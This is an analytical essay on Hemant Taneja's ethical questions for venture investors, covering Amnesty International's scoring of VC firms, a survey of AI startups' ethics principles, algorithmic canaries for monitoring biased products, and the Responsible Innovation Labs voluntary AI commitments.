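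Now suppose the gamble also does $90 million of damage to people outside the company, whether it succeeds or fails. Its average value to society is then $10 million, compared with $25 million for the sale. The investors still prefer the gamble because they do not pay for the damage, which falls on people who had no part in the bargain.

Facebook shows how large the temptation can be. According to Amnesty International, the venture capital firm Accel bought about 10% of the company for $12.7 million in 2005 and made over $9 billion when Facebook went public in 2012, roughly 700 times its investment. The Cambridge Analytica scandal came six years later. An investor who turned Facebook down in 2005 over its answers to the eight questions would have missed one of the best deals in the history of venture capital.

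Competition makes it even harder for investors to be strict. According to Stanford eCorner, Taneja told his Stanford audience that venture capitalists sell money, "the ultimate commodity", and warned against "too much governance tax in the early days". He wanted investors to help founders build rather than judge them. That approach may make General Catalyst more attractive to founders, but his own questions require judgement in those early days.

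### The "false choice"

Taneja responds to this sort of objection by saying that investors face "a false choice between impact and returns". He predicted in the Stanford eCorner talk that the best businesses of the next period would offer both. He also said that General Catalyst looked for "endurance strategies" instead of exit strategies, and wanted to support companies through their years on the public markets.

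Holding shares for longer helps, because the investor will still own part of the company when more of its scandals and lawsuits arrive. But Taneja's reply mainly covers companies that are both useful and profitable, which any investor would want, rather than the difficult case of a company that profits by harming people who cannot make it pay for the harm.

A formula in Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, makes the difficulty clear. They write the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, as

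RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. In the startup example, the $90 million of damage appears nowhere in the formula, because it does not affect the investors' returns. It would enter only if a court, an insurer or a regulator made the company bear some of the cost. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures about AI systems, along with insurance and audits, to tie the risks of AI more closely to financial risk. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

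### What investors did

Amnesty International examined investors' practices twice after Taneja's essay, using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles call on companies to identify, prevent and account for the harm they do to human rights, and they also apply to investors, including venture capital firms.

In March 2021 Amnesty International wrote to 50 of the largest venture capital firms and three accelerators, which train and fund very young startups. Six replied, but General Catalyst did not. Researchers found no evidence of human rights due diligence at 44 of the 53. Only Atomico, a European firm, had a process that might meet the UN standard. Atomico said it had turned down investments because of possible social or environmental harm. Amnesty International UK's *World's top ten venture capital firms all failing over human rights due diligence* named General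 Catalyst among the eight of the ten largest firms that showed no evidence of human rights checks.

Amnesty relied on websites and letters, so it could have missed checks that firms kept private, and Taneja's questions do not use the language of human rights. Still, Taneja, a leader of General Catalyst, had published his list of questions about social harm two years earlier, so the firm should have been able to describe easily how it used them.

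The December 2023 survey covered ten large venture capital firms and two accelerators that had invested in generative AI. General Catalyst was among them and again did not reply, nor did any of the others. Amnesty International scored each on its public commitments, policies, due diligence and support for the companies it funds.

| Firm | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Techstars | 12 |
| Insight Partners | 8 |
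| General Catalyst | 6 |
| The other nine | 0 |

General Catalyst earned half of its points for public commitments. Some of the rest came from signing the voluntary AI commitments that Taneja helped launch a month earlier. Amnesty's findings on due diligence are inconsistent. Amnesty reports in the main text that the firm was introducing checks for risks such as bias and discrimination, but states in the scorecard that the firm had disclosed nothing on the subject. General Catalyst ranked third, a real improvement on 2021, but the improvement was mostly in what it had promised.

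The nine firms with no points had made 88 of the 109 generative AI investments that Amnesty counted, so a founder who disliked General Catalyst's questions could easily turn to other investors. One of the nine was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had recently listed "social responsibility", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for what he saw as a campaign against technology. Taneja had not persuaded his most prominent competitors, at least by the end of 2023.

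### What AI startups did

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), the economists Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups between January and March 2021 and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6%. Startups that care about ethics may have been more willing to answer, which would make the industry look better in the results than it is.

In the main analysis, 58% of the startups had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 23% of all the startups had turned down business, 21% had stopped using some of their training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. More than half of those with principles had done at least one of these things. This is more encouraging than the Amnesty reviews, since giving up a sale goes further than publishing a statement. However, the founders were reporting on themselves, and some may have credited their principles for decisions they would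 have made anyway.

The survey offers little support for the idea that venture capitalists bring about such behaviour. The paper's abstract links earlier funding from institutional investors to having principles, but in the detailed results, institutional funding at the first major round or later, taken alone, was associated with a 25-percentage-point lower chance of having them. The positive link appears only in a model that combines institutional funding with having raised money before the end of 2019. Even in that model, the combined estimates make startups with both about 17 percentage points less likely to have principles than startups with neither. These figures come from a few dozen funded firms at most, so they do not show that investors make startups less ethical either. The abstract of the later version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), does not mention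 institutional funding.

Two other links were stronger. Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 points more likely to have principles and 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of them. Startups that had changed their staffing or deleted data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. Bessen and colleagues do not claim that either experience caused the difference. Careful founders may be better at winning large partners and obeying privacy law. But if outside pressure played a part, it came more clearly from business partners and regulators than from investors.

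## From the essay to the 2023 AI commitments

An investor could ask a founder the essay's eight questions once, and neither would have to think about the answers again. After the essay, Taneja looked for something more lasting. In March 2021 the Stanford professor Tom Byers asked him which questions now mattered most, and Taneja replied that all eight fell under "mindset and mechanisms", according to Stanford eCorner. Mindset is whether founders, product teams and investors think hard enough about the change they will cause and the people it will affect. Mechanisms are the routines that keep checking for harm afterwards.

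The essay is mostly about mindset. Mechanisms are easier for an investor to check, because they leave measurements behind.

Byers credited the essay with influencing how Stanford teaches entrepreneurship, and called Taneja "sort of a godparent" to the change. By his account, all 24 teachers at his centre, the Stanford Technology Ventures Program, agreed with Taneja, and ethics was now part of every course. He conceded that the new vocabulary had become "a little bit of buzzwords". The centre also houses Steve Blank's courses on the lean startup, the movement to which the minimum viable product belongs. Byers was hosting Taneja when he praised him, and Facebook's scandals would have pushed universities in this direction anyway.

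### How an algorithmic canary works

Taneja's favourite mechanism was the algorithmic canary, named after the birds miners used to detect gas. He developed the idea with Nitin Nohria, a former dean of Harvard Business School, in a January 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Managing the Unintended Consequences of Your Innovations*, which The Wealth Advisor reprinted. A year later, in his book *Intended Consequences*, he defined a canary as AI built to watch another AI, and said it was needed because no person can look through billions of data points. Built In published the passage as *AI Gone Wild* (2022).

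One of the dangers he had described to Gil in 2018 was sales software that stops some groups of people from even hearing about a product. Suppose an online lender lets an algorithm choose which small-business owners see its advertisements, and the algorithm learns that younger owners click more often. It gradually stops showing the advertisements to owners over 60. Nobody at the lender intended this, and sales look excellent. A canary might work as follows:

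1. Before launch, the team chooses a measure, such as the share of eligible owners in each age group who see an advertisement each week.
2. The team sets a limit. The alarm will go off if any group's share falls below 80% of the highest group's share.
3. In week six, 50% of owners under 40 see an advertisement but only 30% of those over 60 do. The second figure is 60% of the first, so the canary raises the alarm.
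4. A named manager investigates, restores an earlier version of the algorithm if necessary, and reports to the board.

The figures are invented, and Taneja never published a design this specific. He and Nohria did recommend that companies track canaries alongside their other performance indicators, and that a board committee or an independent body oversee the results. They did not say how bad a reading must be to require action, or who may switch off a profitable feature.

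A canary detects only the harms it was designed to detect. Taneja describes a Scottish football club whose automatic camera could not tell the ball from a referee's bald head. A canary would have caught the mistake only if an engineer had thought to measure how far the camera strayed from play. Taneja and Nohria admitted that the hard part is deciding what to train canaries to catch. They offered a starting list that included misinformation, breaches of privacy, social isolation and the concentration of market power. Some of these aims conflict. The lender's canary requires people's ages, so the company must collect more personal data to find out whether it is discriminating.

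Their main evidence that canaries could work was Grover, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92% accuracy. But Grover detected authorship, which is a poor guide to whether news is true, because people write plenty of false news and a machine can write an accurate match report. Authorship has become a worse guide as honest writers have taken up AI.

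The 2021 article also went further than the essay in its proposals for regulation. Taneja and Nohria cited the Food and Drug Administration, which examines new drugs for harm before companies may sell them, and imagined other agencies reviewing new technologies in a similar way, but faster. They also wanted innovators to jointly propose ways to regulate themselves, and Taneja pursued this second idea.

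### The five pledges

Taneja co-founded the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) with Jon Zieger, a former general counsel of Stripe, and others. RIL announced its charter and first members in June 2022 (TMCnet, 2022) and turned to AI the following year. Large companies already had specialists in AI safety, but "early-stage companies don't have that", RIL adviser Lauren Wagner said in Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use for startups* (2023).

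A working group of 20 people met weekly over the summer of 2023 to write guidance. One of its stated goals was to "move fast to reduce risk", although Taneja's essay had declared the era of "move fast and break things" over. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* lists three members from General Catalyst, others from Meta, Salesforce, Anthropic and several AI startups, and a dean from MIT. None came from a trade union or a consumer group, although RIL also invited comments from a wider coalition that included civil society.

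RIL launched the "Voluntary Responsible AI Commitments for Startups and Investors" on 14 November 2023 in San Francisco, alongside Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Thirty-five investment firms and more than 15 other companies had signed. Raimondo's department had given RIL feedback on its drafts. According to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing*, she said the country could not have such commitments only "from the biggest AI companies".

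The investors agreed to consider the Responsible AI Protocol, a 15-page guide, during due diligence and to encourage the companies they fund to follow it, according to Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*. The table pairs the headings of the five pledges, as listed in Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, with the closest questions in Taneja's essay.

| Pledge | Closest questions in the essay | What the protocol suggests |
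|---|---|---|
| "Secure organizational buy-in on responsible AI" | 5 (using data and AI responsibly) | Regular meetings of staff from across the company |
| "Foster trust through transparency" | 5 (explaining algorithms) | A public statement of risks, and a "model card" describing each version of an AI model |
| "Forecast AI risks & benefits" | 1 (systemic change) | An assessment of reliability, security, bias and data |
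| "Audit and test to ensure product safety" | 2 (sustaining the product's virtue) | Monitoring for errors, human involvement in decisions, limits on other uses |
| "Make regular and ongoing improvements" | 2, and 4 (staying accountable during growth) | New forecasts and tests as the product changes |

The commitments mainly add audits and written records to what the essay proposed. The essay called for a founder to explain an algorithm in conversation, while a model card is a document that a customer or a later investor can check. The monitoring in the commitments resembles a canary, though they don't use that term.

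The pledges don't cover how fast a company should grow, whether it helps others to innovate, or how it promotes diversity. The protocol mentions bias in AI systems, but no pledge covers the make-up of the teams that build them. Venture capitalists make most of their money from growth and market power, so far fewer than 35 firms would probably have signed a pledge to accept less of either.

The headings commit signatories to activities but do not specify a test result that should stop a release or a forecast that should make an investor decline to invest. The language had also softened since the summer, when RIL called the protocol an "accountability mechanism". By the launch, InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* was calling it a how-to guide.

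Taneja's reasoning about regulation had hardly changed since 2019. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two weeks earlier, and Taneja noted in his launch statement that most of Silicon Valley had denounced it. He thought the order was "largely just reporting requirements" so far, but saw a risk that it would grow into regulation that slowed innovation and made American businesses uncompetitive. He advised working with Washington instead of fighting it, as he had in the essay's eighth question.

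His partners in government hoped instead that the commitments would lead to regulation. In Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), a senior Commerce official said that they could "serve as a bridge to regulation", while the reporter thought that they were partly meant to head it off. Both sides could support the same document because it did not settle whether regulation should follow.

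### Too much or too little

Marc Andreessen responded to the commitments with "Absolutely not." Critics on X treated the signatories as a list of investors for founders to avoid. The Information later profiled Taneja in a piece titled *The Startup Investor Who Earned Andreessen's Ire*.

Andreessen had argued a month earlier in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that AI could prevent many deaths, for instance from car crashes and disease, so more people would die if it were slowed down. This is a fair challenge to Taneja, whose questions deal much more with the harm a product might do than with the harm of releasing it late. The pledges do slightly better here, because they include forecasting benefits as well as risks.

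The protocol may also be harder for small companies to follow. A five-person startup has to write its own risk assessments and model cards, while Meta and Salesforce, whose ethics officers helped draft the guidance, have staff for it. But a startup could ignore the protocol without penalty. The pledges could slow companies down only if investors refused to fund those that didn't follow them or legislators later made them compulsory.

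Other people had the opposite complaint, that unenforced promises bind nobody. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from large AI companies in July 2023, but the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, said its aim was to spread "a mindset of responsibility", according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). He expected founders to check that their investors kept RIL's commitments, and investors to check founders. That is a weak safeguard, since both own shares in the company and would lose money by exposing a problem.

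Wildeford gives a better defence in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He argues that legislators need evidence that a practice works before they require it, and that voluntary use can provide it. To provide that evidence, signatories have to publish what they tried, what it cost and whether it prevented anything.

### Whether the signatories complied

More than 100 investment funds and other organisations had signed the commitments by February 2024, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* (2024). The law firm expected signatories to ask startups for detailed testing plans and evidence that someone had tried to make the product go wrong.

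Neither RIL nor anyone else appears to have published a check on whether they did. Radical Ventures, a Canadian signatory, has shown other investors how to apply its framework for judging AI companies at a workshop led by a researcher from the Ada Lovelace Institute. This is useful work, but Radical Ventures describes the framework as its own project, so the pledge may have had little to do with it.

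A 2026 survey of 56 venture capital professionals provides indirect evidence, since it did not single out RIL's signatories. Nearly three-quarters thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially, but only 14%, about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as "good", and 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. The figures come from ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, whose author works for an organisation that offers investors training on the subject. Investors with no interest in the topic had little reason to reply, so the industry as a whole may be further behind.

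RIL never had the means to police its members. MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs* records a grant of $400,000 over two years from 2023. Spread over 100 signatories, that is $2,000 each per year, which would not pay for a serious audit even if RIL had spent the whole grant on audits. RIL did bring people together, absorbing a similar group, the Startups and Society Initiative, and holding a summit with it for more than 700 people. But it published less guidance after the launch. The resources page of the Responsible Innovation Labs newsletter lists only three later items: two on American elections in 2024 and one called "Growth, for Good", probably from June 2025.

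### Taneja in 2025 and 2026

Taneja still thinks a business can be both profitable and ethical. He said so at Northeastern University while discussing *The Transformation Principles*, his 2025 book with Kevin Maney. Northeastern Global News reported that the first of the book's nine principles is about a business having a soul. Another is that "radical collaboration beats disruption", according to *Navigating Ambiguity Is More Valuable Than Predicting the Future* (2025), Taneja's extract from the book.

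Taneja still asks the essay's first question, about systemic change, but now asks it of the whole industry. *The typical American plan to study for 22 years and work for 40* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called this plan "broken" in January 2026. He has also warned that AI could challenge every human skill within 30 years, in The Wall Street Journal's *Why This VC Says AI and Robotics Will Put Every Human Job at Risk*.

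That July, Taneja told the writer Packy McCormick to think of Silicon Valley as a single business offering society a product, and to ask whether people want it. He repeated his 2018 story about truck drivers who live longer without work, according to The Transcript Desk's *Hemant Taneja & Packy McCormick on Rethinking Venture in an Era of Concentration*. Considering Silicon Valley as a whole partly fixes a weakness of the essay, in which each investor examines one company at a time. But no single investor can act on the answer, and Taneja's own investments raise the same question. General Catalyst helped start Hippocratic AI, whose AI nurse costs a tenth as much as a human one. Taneja stressed that it lets a hospital care for people at home who previously got no such help. A hospital short of money could also use it to employ fewer nurses.

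General Catalyst now owns a hospital system, Summa, in Akron, Ohio, where about eight of its healthcare startups work together. Taneja said that they bring in only proven methods, which fits his earlier view that loose experiments don't belong in medicine. However, the firm has a stake in both the hospital and the startups, so it has a financial interest in deciding that a product is ready.

His view on the fourth question, about growth, has changed a lot. In 2018 he told Gil, "I am convinced that scale has run its course." In 2026 he told McCormick that his firm had to rethink what scale means, and that even a $10 billion company might not be enough to count as a great founder's life's work. TBPN Digest's *Hemant Taneja on AI-era growth rates, healthcare transformation* (2025), a summary of an October 2025 interview, reports that General Catalyst now routinely sees companies grow from $1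 million to $15–20 million in yearly revenue at a pace that used to be exceptional.

The question covered both the best growth rate for each company and how the company would stay accountable as it grew. Taneja could reply that AI has raised the best rate by reducing the need to hire. But if a product reaches millions of people in a few months, its makers have much less time to notice harm and correct it.

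His view of easy money has changed too. In 2018 he complained that cheap capital had led many companies to attempt too much. More recently he told Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, "I always think bubbles are good", because they draw money and talent into new fields. Railways and the internet did survive after investors overpaid for them, but a burst bubble also hurts employees and pension savers, whom the essay would have counted as stakeholders. Taneja has at least been cautious in valuing his own firm's investments. He told McCormick that the firm cut the stated value of its portfolio by 40% after the pandemic boom.

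The investment in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows the change most clearly. Taneja had once said that companies building such models were not for him, because competition might wipe out the returns. He then invested at a valuation of $60 billion, and by July 2026 McCormick was calling Anthropic Taneja's largest investment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and became a $1.5 trillion company. That is 25 times the valuation at which Taneja invested, before allowing for shares issued in between.

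Taneja gave McCormick commercial reasons. He had not foreseen how quickly the leading laboratories would pull ahead, or that chief executives in every industry would adopt the technology at once. He had also dropped the essay's warning to founders against building black-box AI. By September 2023 he expected every company to use models that are "effectively black boxes", and told Axios that the question was how to use them responsibly.

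Taneja is more worried than ever about market power, which the pledges left out. He told McCormick that Anthropic must decide how much profit to take from its customers' industries, since taking too much would conflict with its role as a platform. He has also backed Mistral, a French company that releases models others can run themselves, and urges governments to build their own AI infrastructure.

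According to General Catalyst, Taneja described the greatest risk from AI in his third quarterly review as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Taneja thinks that nations and laboratories keep racing because none can risk falling behind, and that low trust makes this worse. In 2018 he had told Gil that a careful company could ignore its rivals and grow at its own pace. The usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma is an enforceable agreement. If Taneja is right now, a voluntary pledge is a poor remedy, because a laboratory that keeps it loses ground to those that do not.
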